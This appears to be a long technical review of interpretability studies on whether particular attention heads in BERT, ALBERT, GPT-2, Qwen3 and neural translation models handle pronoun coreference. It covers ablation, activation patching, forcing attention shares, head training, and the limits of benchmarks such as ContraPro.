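Here *A* is a set of other heads that remain switched on, *V* is the model's accuracy, and *Q* is the collection of sets tried. In the example where either head is enough, head A adds 40 points when head B is off and nothing when B is on, so its value is 20. Head B's value is also 20, so neither head looks useless any more. To save computing time, however, Fekete and Bjerva stop sampling once fewer than half of the heads remain. A head with several backups would therefore still get a low value, because at least one backup would usually be on.

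### Removing ten heads from BERT

Fekete and Bjerva calculated these values for BERT-base on BLiMP, a collection of 67 English constructions with 1,000 pairs of sentences each. In each pair, one sentence is grammatical and the other isn't, as in "Gina explains Alan fires himself" and "Alan explains Gina fires himself". They first trained a classifier, along with small add-on matrices inside BERT, to tell which of two sentences was grammatical. They mixed up the pairs in training so that the classifier couldn't just compare two nearly identical sentences.

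Each construction then had a list of 144 values, one for each head, and an algorithm grouped constructions with similar lists into ten clusters. Most constructions with reflexive pronouns ended up in the same few clusters. For each construction, Fekete and Bjerva removed the ten heads with the highest values, about 7% of the total, and tested the model on the other constructions. For constructions in the main reflexive cluster, this hurt the model's performance significantly more on others in the cluster than on those outside it. The same was true of two of the other five clusters they compared.

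This result is partly due to the method, because the algorithm grouped constructions for which the same heads mattered, so removing those heads was bound to hurt the whole cluster. But the algorithm had no information about grammar, so it could have put different kinds of reflexive sentence in separate clusters. The result suggests that BERT handles many of them with an overlapping set of heads, and that the adapted model needs at least some of these heads to judge reflexives correctly.

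The experiment removes ten heads at once, so it does not test head 5-4 on its own. It also does not show that the heads find antecedents. In another pair from BLiMP, "A girl couldn't reveal herself" and the same sentence with "himself", the model only has to detect a word for a female person to choose correctly.

### Flattening one layer of BERT

Toneva and Wehbe (2019), in *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing*, made BERT's attention uniform in a study that used its vectors to predict the brain activity of eight people who had read a chapter of a Harry Potter book in a scanner. To their surprise, the vectors from the early layers predicted brain activity better when attention in those layers was uniform, at least for contexts of up to 25 words. They therefore tested whether the same change also made BERT better at grammar.

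The tests hide one word and compare BERT's scores for a correct and an incorrect form, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. The choice might be between "is" and "are" for a verb, or between "himself" and "themselves" for a reflexive, as in "the manager that the guards like hurt himself". This sentence resembles the one about the lord and the prince, but its two nouns differ in number, so only one of them fits each form.

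The table gives the accuracy of the original BERT and of six altered versions, each with one flattened layer. The last row gives accuracy on a test of verbs with a similar structure, as in "the game the guards hate is bad".

| Test | Sentences | Original | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reflexive, simple sentence | 280 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
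| Reflexive inside an embedded clause | 3,360 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Reflexive across a relative clause | 22,400 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Verb across a relative clause without "that" | 19,680 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

Flattening attention in layer 5 lowers accuracy on reflexives across a relative clause from 0.80 to 0.66, the largest drop in the reflexive tests, but raises accuracy on simple reflexives from 0.94 to 1.00. This may be because flat attention gives "himself" an average of the whole sentence, and a simple sentence has only one noun that could be the antecedent. When a relative clause adds a second noun, the average mixes the two, and the model needs a way to tell them apart.

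Toneva and Wehbe don't report whether the differences for layers 3 to 5 are statistically significant. A drop of 14 points across 22,400 sentences couldn't be due to chance if the sentences were independent, but they are far from independent, because programs build such test sentences from a limited stock of words and templates.

This is the most suggestive evidence about head 5-4, but it is limited for several reasons. Most obviously, the change affected all 12 heads of the layer. Flattening layer 4 lowered accuracy on the same reflexives almost as much, and flattening either layer also lowered accuracy on the verb test, by 14 points for layer 4 and 11 for layer 5. A verb doesn't refer to anything, so these layers may help BERT work out which noun belongs to which clause, which both tests require.

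To get uniform attention weights, Toneva and Wehbe set the query and key matrices to zero, but they also replaced the value matrices with identity matrices, which copy their input unchanged. The heads therefore lost both their choice of where to attend and the content they had learned to extract, and either loss could have caused the drop.

Head 5-4 may not even be in the layer whose flattening lowered accuracy to 0.66. Toneva and Wehbe number BERT's layers from 1 to 12. If Clark and colleagues do the same, head 5-4 is in that layer. If they count from 0, as programmers often do, it is in the sixth layer, and flattening that one left accuracy almost unchanged at 0.79. Both studies used the base size of BERT, but Toneva and Wehbe don't state whether they used the version that distinguishes capital letters or the one that doesn't. Google trained the two separately, so head 4 of layer 5 may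 function differently in each.

A proper test would alter head 5-4 alone, then the other heads in its layer one at a time for comparison, and measure how often BERT fills a gap with the right pronoun or name. A small drop in accuracy could still mean that other heads had compensated for the change.

### "She", "he" and the nurse

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, came closer to intervening on the attention from a pronoun to its possible antecedents. They studied gender bias, mainly in the left-to-right model GPT-2. In one example, the model scores two continuations of "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". One is "was caring", which makes sense if "she" is the nurse, and the other is "was screaming", which makes sense if "she" is the farmer. A model that relies on stereotypes will link "she" to the nurse and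 "he" to the farmer.

Changing "she" to "he" makes "was screaming" more probable relative to "was caring". To measure how much of this shift goes through a particular head, Vig and colleagues left "she" in the text but gave the head the attention weights it would have had with "he". The rest of the model changed only as a result of this substitution. They call the resulting shift in relative probability the head's indirect effect.

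In the small version of GPT-2, which also has 144 heads, changing 10 heads in this way had as much effect as changing all of them. The first six heads that Vig and colleagues selected were in layers 4 and 5. In one of their examples, head 5-10 attends from "she" to the stereotypical candidate, head 5-8 to the words after it, and head 4-6 to the other candidate. Because Vig and colleagues changed only attention weights, their result is direct evidence that how a model continues a sentence depends on where certain heads attend from a pronoun.

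They also compared the effect of changing all heads at once with the sum of the effects of changing each head separately. If some heads had served as backups for others, the joint effect should have been much larger than the sum. The two differed by at most about 11% in any version of GPT-2, so the heads seem to work fairly independently for this behaviour.

The results for BERT were less clear. BERT fills gaps in a text rather than continuing it, so there is no single obvious way to score a continuation of several words. In BERT-large, a few heads seemed to produce most of the effect under one scoring method, but not under another. The study measures bias rather than accuracy, because when the text breaks off after "she", the pronoun could refer to either the nurse or the farmer.

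### Four versions of each Winograd pair

Yamakoshi and colleagues tested sentences in which the pronoun has a correct referent. They hid the pronoun in their 200 Winograd-style pairs and compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two nouns in its place. They wrote each pair in four versions to separate knowledge about the situation from grammar.

| Condition | Start of both sentences | First ending | Second ending |
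| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Context | Paul tried to call George but ___ | wasn't successful | wasn't available |
| Context and syntax | They tried to call George but ___ | weren't successful | wasn't available |
| Syntax only | They tried to call George but ___ | weren't ___ | wasn't ___ |
| Synonym | Paul tried to call George but ___ | wasn't accessible | wasn't available |

In the first condition, only the meaning of the last word shows whether the gap stands for Paul or George. In the third, that word is missing and the verb's number gives the answer. The synonym condition is a control in which the two sentences differ in wording but have the same antecedent, so swapping information between them shouldn't matter.

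The swapping works as follows:

1. Run the model on both sentences of a pair and store the vectors for every token at every layer.
2. Run it on the first sentence again, but at one layer replace the vector of one token with the vector from the second sentence.
3. Let the rest of the model continue as usual, and read off the new probabilities for the two nouns.
4. Do this for other tokens and layers, and in the other direction, and average the results.

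The measure is an odds ratio. If $N_A$ is the right noun for the sentence and $N_B$ the wrong one, then

$$E = \frac{P_{\text{before}}(N_A)\,/\,P_{\text{before}}(N_B)}{P_{\text{after}}(N_A)\,/\,P_{\text{after}}(N_B)}$$

Suppose the model gives Paul a probability of 0.06 and George 0.02, so the odds are 3 to 1 for Paul. After the swap, Paul has 0.02 and George 0.04, so the odds fall to 0.5 to 1. The odds ratio is 3 divided by 0.5, or 6, and its natural logarithm is about 1.8. A swap with no effect gives a ratio of 1 and a logarithm of 0. A negative logarithm means that the swap raised the odds of the right noun. The measure depends only on the nouns' relative probabilities, so the result would be the same if all four probabilities were a hundred times smaller. Yamakoshi and colleagues note that this could make it noisy when neither noun is a likely filler.

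### Why ALBERT and not BERT

A swap can reveal how a model reaches the right answer only on pairs that the model gets right. BERT-base got just 22 pairs (11%) right in the context condition, which Yamakoshi and colleagues considered too few for a detailed analysis. They concentrated on the largest version of ALBERT, which got both sentences right in 63 pairs (31.5%), compared with 94.1% for people. Most of the results come from pairs that ALBERT also got right in the syntax-only condition, of which there were 58, judging by the reported statistics.

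Another advantage of ALBERT for this kind of study is that all 12 of its layers share the same parameters. It therefore has only 64 different heads, and head 8 in layer 3 has the same matrices as head 8 in layer 10. Researchers can follow one head through the model, but ALBERT's heads are hard to compare with BERT's, because the heads in each BERT layer learned their own functions.

Yamakoshi and colleagues swapped whole layers in BERT and the other models. In every model, information from the changed word reached the gap. In the large version of RoBERTa and the three larger versions of ALBERT, it also reached the two nouns and the rest of the sentence. BERT, even in its large version, showed no sign of this second route. This may be why BERT is bad at these problems, or the route may be hard to detect in a model that solves so few of them.

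### The route through ALBERT

At first, the information that decides the answer stays at the changed word. Swapping that word's vector in an early layer strongly shifts ALBERT's preference towards the other noun, but this effect starts to fade around layer 9. Swaps begin to have an effect at the gap from layer 6, at the remaining words of the sentence from layer 7, and at the two nouns from layer 9. In the example about Paul and George, the remaining words include "tried to call" and the comma, which may collect information about a whole phrase. Swaps between synonyms have no significant effect in any layer.

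To see which heads move the information, Yamakoshi and colleagues swapped the parts of each head separately. Swapping a token's query changes which tokens it attends to, swapping its key changes how much other tokens attend to it, and swapping its value changes the information it passes to them. They also swapped each head's output, which combines all three. Of the 64 heads, 23 had a significant effect on the answer in at least one layer and place. The table lists the five they describe in detail.

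| Head | What the swap changed | Where the effect was significant | Apparent role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | Value of the changed word | Layer 6 | Copies its information to the rest of the sentence |
| 8 | Value of the changed word | Layer 10 | Does the same |
| 45 | Output at the two nouns | Layer 8 | Brings the information to the nouns |
| 53 | Output at the two nouns | Layer 11 | Does the same |
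| 60 | Key of the two nouns | Layer 11, the last | Lets the gap attend to the right noun |

So "successful" first affects the words around it, these words affect "Paul" and "George", and in the last layer the gap attends to one of the two names. The layers in the table overlap, though, so these steps are not strictly sequential. Head 8 still takes information from the changed word in layer 10, after head 45 has already written to the nouns.

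A study of attention weights would pick out head 60 as the coreference head, since it connects the gap to the antecedent. But which name it attends to depends on the keys, and the keys depend on what earlier heads have added to the vectors for the two names. This supports the suspicion that a head can attend to the right noun because another part of the model has selected it. In the chicken example, the query of "it" had to contain the information from "tired". ALBERT seems to rely at least partly on the other option, marking the nouns.

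In the syntax-only condition, where "weren't" or "wasn't" is the only clue, the information takes a shorter path, mostly straight from the verb to the gap. Swaps at the gap have the largest effect from about layer 7. Head 8 takes part in both conditions. In the syntax-only condition, it mainly moves information from the verb to the gap, but when the meaning of the last word matters, it also writes to places like the comma. A score for "the" coreference head in a model could therefore depend on which kind of clue the test sentences contain.

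Yamakoshi and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They considered whether ALBERT might be using word associations, much as anyone would guess that a pie rather than a boat "was tasty" without reading the rest of the sentence. Comparing only the initial vectors of the changed word and the two nouns gave the right answer for 9 or 10 of the 63 pairs, depending on the similarity measure, so simple associations don't explain most of ALBERT's successes. But ALBERT succeeded on fewer than a third of the pairs, and different heads might matter in a model that solved the rest.

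### "Them" or "her" in Qwen3

*A Circuit for Plural Reference* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2026), the most recent of these studies, examines how a model chooses between a singular and a plural pronoun after a text such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at". Both "her" and "them" are natural next words here. If John saw "Mary and her bike" instead, "them" is odd, because people don't wave at bikes.

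Dang and colleagues' main model, Qwen3-1.7B, has much the same preferences as people in psychological experiments. They fitted a regression to the probability of the plural pronoun minus that of the singular. The estimated difference is 0.33 after "Mary and David", 0.13 after "Mary and her brother", −0.53 after "Mary and her bike", and −0.34 after "Mary with David".

For the interventions, they generated 300 texts that favour "them" and 300 that don't, and kept only the plural texts for which the model predicted a plural pronoun. In a method they call patching, they ran the model on the "bike" text, stored its internal values, and put one of those values into a run on the "sister" text. They then measured the percentage change in the probability of "them". If the probability falls from 0.40 to 0.30, the score is −25.

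Dang and colleagues used activation patching and path patching. Activation patching lets later parts of the model respond to the change, so the score includes indirect effects. Path patching holds other parts at their original values and measures only the direct effect. Of the 28 attention layers, only layer 23 had a direct effect on the pronoun. The researchers then worked backwards from that layer and divided the important heads into three groups.

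- **Pronoun selection heads**, L23H12 and L23H13 (heads 12 and 13 of layer 23), act at the last word, "at". They attend to both "Mary" and "sister" when the model is about to write "them". In the bike texts, L23H12 attends to "Mary".
- **Plurality formation heads** are in earlier layers and send information to the selection heads. The strongest, L17H9, attends from "at" to the whole of "Mary and her sister". With "bike" it attends only as far as "her", and with "with" in place of "and" it nearly ignores the second person.
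- **A pronoun interpretation head**, L13H6, attends from "he" to "John" and from "her" to "Mary". When Dang and colleagues added "them" to the end of the text, it attended to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister".

L13H6 is the closest parallel to head 5-4, a comparison Dang and colleagues also make. They report that L13H6 affects around 25% of the probability difference. This is a sizeable effect for one head, but it doesn't mean the head provides a quarter of the model's coreference ability, because the effects of single heads can overlap and needn't add up to 100%.

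The figure also doesn't measure the links that make L13H6 look like a coreference head. Dang and colleagues found considerable effects only when they patched the last word or the word they had changed, such as "sister". They base all their findings on those two places, neither of which is a pronoun. The evidence that the head links "he" to "John" therefore comes from its attention weights, not from the patching, which shows that the model uses what the head does at other words. Dang and colleagues suggest that L13H6 maps which words belong together and may play no direct part in predicting the pronoun.

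The evidence for the selection heads is stronger because patching them changes the pronoun directly. The more L23H12 attended to "sister" rather than "Mary", the more the model preferred the plural (correlation 0.78). But this correlation is across the sister and bike texts combined, so it may largely reflect the difference between the two sets.

Dang and colleagues patched the parts of a selection head separately. Changing the query at "at" had no effect on the prediction, but changing the key or value of the second noun made "them" much less probable. Head 60 in ALBERT also depended on the keys of the nouns. In both models, the head that attends to the antecedents uses information that earlier layers have attached to them.

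The attention patterns were the same with a second sentence template, "Yesterday, John saw Mary and her sister and waved at". Dang and colleagues also found comparable heads in the smaller Qwen3-0.6B and in GPT-2 medium. However, they tested only pairs joined in one phrase, not pairs split across a sentence, and they leave open whether the heads work only on coreference. The heads are also not the whole mechanism, since changing a late feed-forward part of the model had a strong effect on "them" too. They don't know what that part does.

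## Changing attention heads in translation models and measuring pronoun choice

BERT's head 5-4 still lacks a direct test, but *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models* reports one for individual heads in translation models. Paweł Mąka and colleagues at Maastricht University changed how much each head attended from a pronoun to its antecedent, then measured how often the model preferred the right pronoun in German or French. In an English–German model, suppressing one head's attention to the antecedent lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and strengthening it raised accuracy by more than 5. Some other heads clearly attended to antecedents, but changing their attention had no effect.

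### Translations that differ in one pronoun

The German test was ContraPro, the set of 12,000 subtitle examples from *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation*. In one example, the previous subtitle mentions a bat and the next one reads "It could get tangled in your hair." The German word for "bat", *Fledermaus*, is feminine, so the right translation begins with *Sie*. The test set adds two wrong versions that replace *Sie*, one with *Er* and the other with *Es*. They also change any possessive that has to match the pronoun, because a model could otherwise reject them just for bad grammar. The model calculates a probability for each version, and its answer counts as correct if the right version has the highest probability.

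ContraPro's examples were selected automatically by running coreference resolvers on the subtitles and keeping an example only if the English and German pronouns matched up and so did their antecedents. For *es*, the selection had to rely on the English resolver alone. This probably favours pronouns with clear antecedents, much as CoreNLP's selection did in the Russian study. The antecedent is in the previous sentence in 59% of the examples, in the same sentence in 20%, and further back in the rest.

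For French, Mąka and colleagues used the Large Contrastive Pronoun Testset (LCPT), which has 14,000 subtitle examples of "it" and "they". Yin and colleagues' translators had worked on examples from the same set. LCPT is easier than ContraPro because French has only two genders, so guessing scores 50% instead of 33%, and because 43% of the antecedents are in the same sentence as the pronoun.

### Two models and five links

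OPUS-MT, the smaller of the two models, translates from English into German. Like the original transformer, it has six encoder layers, six decoder layers and eight heads per attention block, for a total of 144 heads. NLLB-200 is a multilingual model from Meta. Mąka and colleagues used its 600-million-parameter version, which has 576 heads.

They trained both models further on a collection of translated talks, placing one or three previous sentences before the current one in both languages. In the tests, the models therefore had the English context and a correct translation of it. The versions without context were tested only on examples where the antecedent was in the same sentence, so their scores are not comparable with those of the other versions.

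| Model | Previous sentences | ContraPro | LCPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPUS-MT | 0 (easier examples) | 81.5% | – |
| OPUS-MT | 1 | 78.4% | – |
| OPUS-MT | 3 | 79.1% | – |
| NLLB-200 | 0 (easier examples) | 80.9% | 95.0% |
| NLLB-200 | 1 | 78.0% | 91.9% |

Giving OPUS-MT three previous sentences instead of one hardly helped, although about a fifth of the antecedents are more than one sentence back. This may be partly because the previous German sentence often contains another pronoun for the same thing, which already shows the gender.

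Mąka and colleagues then examined five links between words. In the bat example, they are:

- from English "it" to "bat", in the encoder
- from the German pronoun to English "bat", in cross-attention
- from the German pronoun to English "it", in cross-attention
- from the German pronoun to the position where the decoder predicts *Fledermaus*
- from the German pronoun to the position where the decoder takes in *Fledermaus*

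The last two differ because a decoder takes in one token at each position and predicts the next. In *eine Fledermaus* ("a bat"), it takes in *eine* and predicts *Fledermaus* at one position, then takes in *Fledermaus* at the following position. "The German pronoun" likewise means the position where the model predicts the pronoun, before taking it in.

### Setting the attention to a chosen share

The researchers first measured each head's average attention for each link and how strongly that attention correlated, across examples, with the model answering correctly. Neither measure shows that the attention affects the model's answer, because a sentence with one obvious antecedent could produce both strong attention and a right answer even if the answer doesn't depend on that head.

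They therefore forced the attention on each link to a chosen share *C*. Let $u_{ij}$ be the score of token *j* for token *i* before the softmax, and let *X* be the set of *n* tokens that make up the antecedent. The scores of all other tokens stay as they are, and *R* is the sum of their exponentials. If every token in *X* gets the same new score $\tilde{u}$, its share of the attention is

$$C = \frac{n\exp(\tilde{u})}{n\exp(\tilde{u}) + R}$$

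Solving for the new score gives

$$\tilde{u} = \log\left(\frac{C}{n(1-C)}\,R\right) \qquad\text{with}\qquad R = \sum_{k \notin X}\exp(u_{ik})$$

Suppose the antecedent is a single token and *R* is 10.

| Chosen share *C* | Exponential needed | New score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | log 0.10 = −2.29 |
| 0.50 | 10 | log 10 = 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 990 | log 990 = 6.90 |

When *C* is 0.99, the other tokens share the remaining 0.01 in the same proportions as before. If accuracy falls, it may be because the head attends less to another useful word. Mąka and colleagues therefore ignored losses in accuracy at 0.99 and gains at 0.01. They found that flattening a head's attention from the pronoun had much the same effect as setting *C* to 0.01.

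When forcing a head, the researchers use the annotated antecedent to decide where it should attend. A gain at 0.99 therefore shows that the model can use what the head would pass on from the right word, but it does not show that the head could find that word without the annotation.

### Heads that matter and heads that don't

The table lists some of the heads that behaved most distinctively on ContraPro. The letters e, c and d stand for encoder, cross- and decoder attention, so d-6-4 is head 4 in the decoder's sixth and last layer.

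| Head | Link | Attends to it already? | Share set to 0.01 | Share set to 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPUS-MT d-6-4 | German pronoun to predicted German noun | yes | falls by over 10 points | rises by 5 to 7 points |
| OPUS-MT e-6-1 | "it" to English noun | yes | falls | rises by 1.6 points, only with three context sentences |
| OPUS-MT e-2-8 | "it" to English noun | no | – | rises by up to 2 points |
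| NLLB-200 e-12-4 | "it" to English noun | yes | no effect | no effect |
| NLLB-200 d-9-9 | German pronoun to German noun taken in | yes | falls | no gain |
| NLLB-200 d-10-6 | German pronoun to German noun | no | – | rises by up to 3 points |

Head d-6-4 fits the description of a coreference head best. It attends to the antecedent, its attention is stronger when the model is right (correlation above 0.3), and accuracy depends on where it attends. It is also in the last layer, so no later attention head can process its output before the model chooses the pronoun. But it doesn't work alone, since OPUS-MT still gets most pronouns right when the head's attention to the noun is suppressed.

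Mąka and colleagues interpret a head like d-9-9 as already contributing as much as it can, because more attention to the antecedent doesn't improve pronoun choice. Heads like d-10-6 attend little to the antecedent, but the model would choose better pronouns if they attended to it more.

Judged by its attention weights alone, e-12-4 would look like a good coreference head, because it attends from "it" to the English noun. Voita and colleagues found 72% agreement with human judgements for the same kind of link. In the French test, e-12-4 and several other encoder heads attended to antecedents, and again changing them made no difference. Mąka and colleagues suggest that such heads serve other purposes. A backup head could also be compensating for the change, or the model may not need the English link because the German or French context already contains the antecedent with its gender. That last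 explanation wouldn't apply to Voita and colleagues' model, which had only English context, so the result doesn't show that changing that model's attention would also make no difference.

The smallest effects call for some caution because the researchers singled out the most notable results from 240 combinations of head and link in OPUS-MT and 960 in NLLB-200. A gain of 1 or 2 points for one head among hundreds is much weaker evidence than the effects of d-6-4, which appeared in all three versions of OPUS-MT.

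The researchers also strengthened heads in pairs to see whether different heads make the same contribution. The gains from the two heads typically overlapped by less than 20% for German and by 15% to 26% for French. With a 20% overlap, two heads that each add 3 points would together add 4.8 rather than 6. These heads are therefore mostly complementary when strengthened. Finding a backup for e-12-4 would require suppressing several heads at once.

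### Why the German side matters most

The largest effects in both models were in decoder attention, which connects the pronoun with the translation so far. This makes sense, because the German noun's gender determines the pronoun, and English "bat" has no gender. No OPUS-MT head paid much attention to the English antecedent when the model was about to write the German pronoun.

Strengthening attention to English "it" in cross-attention head c-5-1 helped more, raising accuracy by 2.4 to 2.8 points. Encoder heads like e-6-1 may already have added information about the bat to the vector for "it".

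The most important heads were also in the upper layers. Mąka and colleagues suggest that the model has to determine that it will write a pronoun before a head can identify the antecedent. More surprisingly, d-6-4 attends to the position where the decoder predicts the noun, rather than the one where it receives the noun as input. In the upper layers, the vector at this position may already represent the predicted noun. A simpler possibility is that the head gets the gender from the article, because the decoder receives the feminine *eine* as input at this position. Researchers could test this with nouns whose article doesn't reveal their gender.

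### Training a head to find the antecedent

Forcing a head requires someone to mark the antecedent, which isn't practical for a working translator. Mąka and colleagues therefore trained selected heads to attend to antecedents by themselves. They used 8,347 examples from the translated talks, in which a rule-based tool had identified the pronoun and its antecedent. The training targets were the scores a head would have with *C* set to 0.99. Training changed only that head's query and key matrices, so it learned where to attend but still extracted the same content.

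| OPUS-MT version | Unchanged | d-6-4 forced | d-6-4 trained | c-5-1 forced | c-5-1 trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No context (easier examples) | 81.5% | 87.2% | 86.4% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| One previous sentence | 78.4% | 83.5% | 82.1% | 80.8% | 80.7% |
| Three previous sentences | 79.1% | 86.3% | 82.0% | 81.6% | 81.2% |

The best result was a gain of 5 points for head d-6-4 without context, and BLEU scores on ordinary talks barely changed. In that version, training achieved 87% of the gain from forcing, compared with 72% with one previous sentence and 41% with three. The right noun is harder to find in longer text, so forcing helps more by pointing to it. Mąka and colleagues note that few training examples had an antecedent two or more sentences back. They also suggest that the vectors reaching the head may not contain enough information to identify the antecedent.

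One reason ordinary training leaves potentially helpful heads unused may be that pronouns like these are rare. The talks contain about 206,000 sentences, and the tool found only 4,531 examples with the antecedent in an earlier sentence, or roughly 2%. In *You Are What You Train*, Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2025) varied the proportion of context-dependent examples in the training data and found that it was strongly associated with how well models performed. Ordinary text may therefore contain too few examples to train heads to find distant antecedents.

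### Training attention on translators' highlights

Yin and colleagues had already tried to improve attention in this way, using the words that professional translators highlighted as helpful, most often the antecedent. The translators chose the right French pronoun 78.4% of the time without context, 90.6% with the previous English sentence, and 93.0% with the previous French sentence instead.

An ordinary model's attention had matched the highlights well only within the English text, so Yin and colleagues added a penalty during training. The penalty grew as the attention from an ambiguous pronoun moved further from an even spread over the highlighted words. They trained one model with the penalty from the start and added it to another only after ordinary translation training.

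| Test | Ordinary model | Guided from the start | Guided later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguous pronouns in its own translations (F-score) | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Other words in its own translations (F-score) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Scoring 4,015 held-out LCPT examples | 90.0% | 91.1% | 90.6% |
| Scoring Bawden and colleagues' 200 examples | 60.0% | 69.0% | 62.5% |
| Scoring highlighted examples, full context | 82.5% | 84.4% | 86.7% |
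| The same, highlighted words hidden | 75.1% | 69.4% | 55.0% |
| The same, a random tenth of context words hidden | 76.0% | 77.0% | 80.4% |
| The same, all context hidden | 65.3% | 67.1% | 68.7% |

Hiding the highlighted words lowered the ordinary model's score by 7 points and the score of the model with later guidance by 32, so the second model evidently relied on these words much more. It even scored lower without them than with no context at all, perhaps because it then relied on the wrong nouns.

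However, the guided models also got extra training on ambiguous pronouns, because a fifth of their training batches came from the highlighted examples. Comparing them with a model trained on the same batches without the penalty would show how much of the improvement came from this extra training. The effect of training a single head, as Mąka and colleagues did, is easier to interpret because almost everything else in the model stays fixed.

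### Scoring a pronoun and writing one

Yin and colleagues' results also show why ContraPro and LCPT scores need careful interpretation. Later guidance raised the F-score for pronouns in the model's own translations from 0.36 to 0.48, but raised its LCPT score by only 0.6 points. A model may assign a higher probability to a sentence with *il* than to the same sentence with *elle* and still write something else. ContraPro's creators also warned that the test shows only that the reference translation is more probable than the wrong versions, and that a completely different sentence could be more probable than any of them.

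Mąka and colleagues' tests also gave the model better context than it would have in practice, because the previous German sentences were correct human translations. A working system has to use its own translations, which might contain a wrong noun or pronoun. For Yin and colleagues' ordinary model, replacing the correct French context with the model's own output lowered BLEU from 33.5 to 29.0. When a model uses its own translations as context, d-6-4 could matter less, or it could pass on errors from one sentence to the next.

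There is a little evidence that the improvement from training d-6-4 carries over to written translations. When the models translated the ContraPro sentences, again with the correct context, BLEU rose by 0.2 to 0.4 points. A small rise is plausible when only a word or two per sentence should change, but we can't tell from BLEU whether the words that changed were the pronouns.

### Passing ContraPro by shortcuts

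A more serious objection is that a model can do well on ContraPro without working out what "it" refers to. In *ContraCAT*, Stojanovski, Krojer and colleagues (2020) trained a transformer that read one previous sentence in both languages. It scored 75.4% on ContraPro, but adding "it is true:" before the previous sentence reduced its score to 64%, although the phrase doesn't affect the antecedent. On a subset of examples, changing an antecedent from, say, "the voice" to "Maria's voice" lowered accuracy from 73% to 58%.

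In another test, they replaced the German antecedent with a synonym of a different gender and changed the correct pronoun to match. For example, the "It" in "The curtain rises. It rises" should be *er* if "curtain" is translated as *der Vorhang*, but *sie* if it is translated as *die Gardine*. Accuracy fell from 70% to 64%. This result is less damaging than the others because a model without context got only 27% of these examples right, so the context-aware model must often have taken the gender from the German noun.

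Stojanovski and colleagues then wrote simple test sentences for separate parts of the task. They also tried to correct the model's tendency to choose *es* by taking training examples where the antecedent was missing from the text and adding copies with the other two pronouns. These examples contain no information about which noun to choose, but they train the model to treat all three pronouns as possible.

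| What the model has to do | Example | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule out a person | The cat and the actress were happy. However it was happier. | 44% | 71% |
| Use repeated words | After a sentence in which a cat eats an apple and an owl drinks water: It ate the apple quickly. | 47% | 51% |
| Use world knowledge | The cat ate the cookie. It was hungry. | 56% | 54% |
| Recognize a reference to an event | The cat ate the carrot. It came as a surprise. | 96% | 46% |
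| Know the noun's gender | I saw a cat. It was big. | 94% | 94% |

The original model could identify the genders of nouns but was poor at choosing which of two nouns a pronoun referred to. In the example with the actress, it always chose *es*, which was right only when the German word for the animal was neuter. After the extra training, its ContraPro score rose from 75.4% to 85.3%, but it hardly improved at using repeated words or world knowledge and got much worse at references to events. Training on the selected examples without the added copies raised the score by only 1.9 points.

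So a 10-point gain on ContraPro, twice the best result from training d-6-4, can come largely from weakening a preference for *es*. Training a head could partly have the same effect, and separate scores for *er*, *sie* and *es* would help show whether it did. The forcing results are harder to explain this way, because forcing changes only how much a head attends to one particular noun, and a general preference for *es* doesn't depend on whether that noun is masculine or feminine. But these results don't show how d-6-4 finds the noun. It could use a shortcut, such as choosing the nearest subject.

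### Heads in large language models

Large language models now do much of the translation that systems like OPUS-MT used to do. These newer models have no separate encoder, so the same heads connect words within each language and between the two. They also have too many combinations of head and link to force every one, since each requires another run through the test set.

In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) used less computation to select the heads worth testing. For each example the model gets wrong, they calculate the gap in probability between the most likely wrong pronoun and the right one, and how this gap would change if a head attended slightly more to the antecedent. If raising a weight from 0.20 to 0.21 would narrow the gap by 0.002, for example, the rate is 0.2 per unit of attention.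 They average these rates over the examples, rank the heads, and force only the top 3% to *C* = 0.99. In three settings where they had also forced every head, the top 1% of the ranking included every head that clearly helped.

They applied the method to four models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, translating from English into German, French, Polish and Russian. As in the older models, some heads improved pronoun choice when forced to attend to the antecedent. Some did so for several links, and some also helped with other problems that depend on context, such as translating English auxiliary verbs.

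Four experiments on EuroLLM 1.7B, a European model that scored 83.1% on ContraPro with one previous sentence, compared forcing a head with training it.

| Head | Link from the German pronoun | Gain when forced | Gain when trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19-4 | to the German noun taken in | 2.8 points | 2.7 points |
| 18-6 | to the German noun taken in | 3.0 points | 2.3 points |
| 18-6 | to the predicted German noun | 2.6 points | 2.0 points |
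| 21-15 | to the English pronoun taken in | 3.6 points | 1.0 point |

Head 21-15 was the most promising under forcing but improved least when trained, so a head's response to forcing does not reliably predict how much training can improve it.

Another EuroLLM head, 14-9, attended strongly from the target pronoun to the English one, but neither strengthening nor suppressing this attention had a statistically significant effect. The researchers think other heads, such as 15-9, provide the same information. Suppressing both heads together would test this. Their selection method could also miss important heads, because it looks for heads that would help by attending more. A head like NLLB-200's d-9-9, which the model needs but which can't improve, could rank low.

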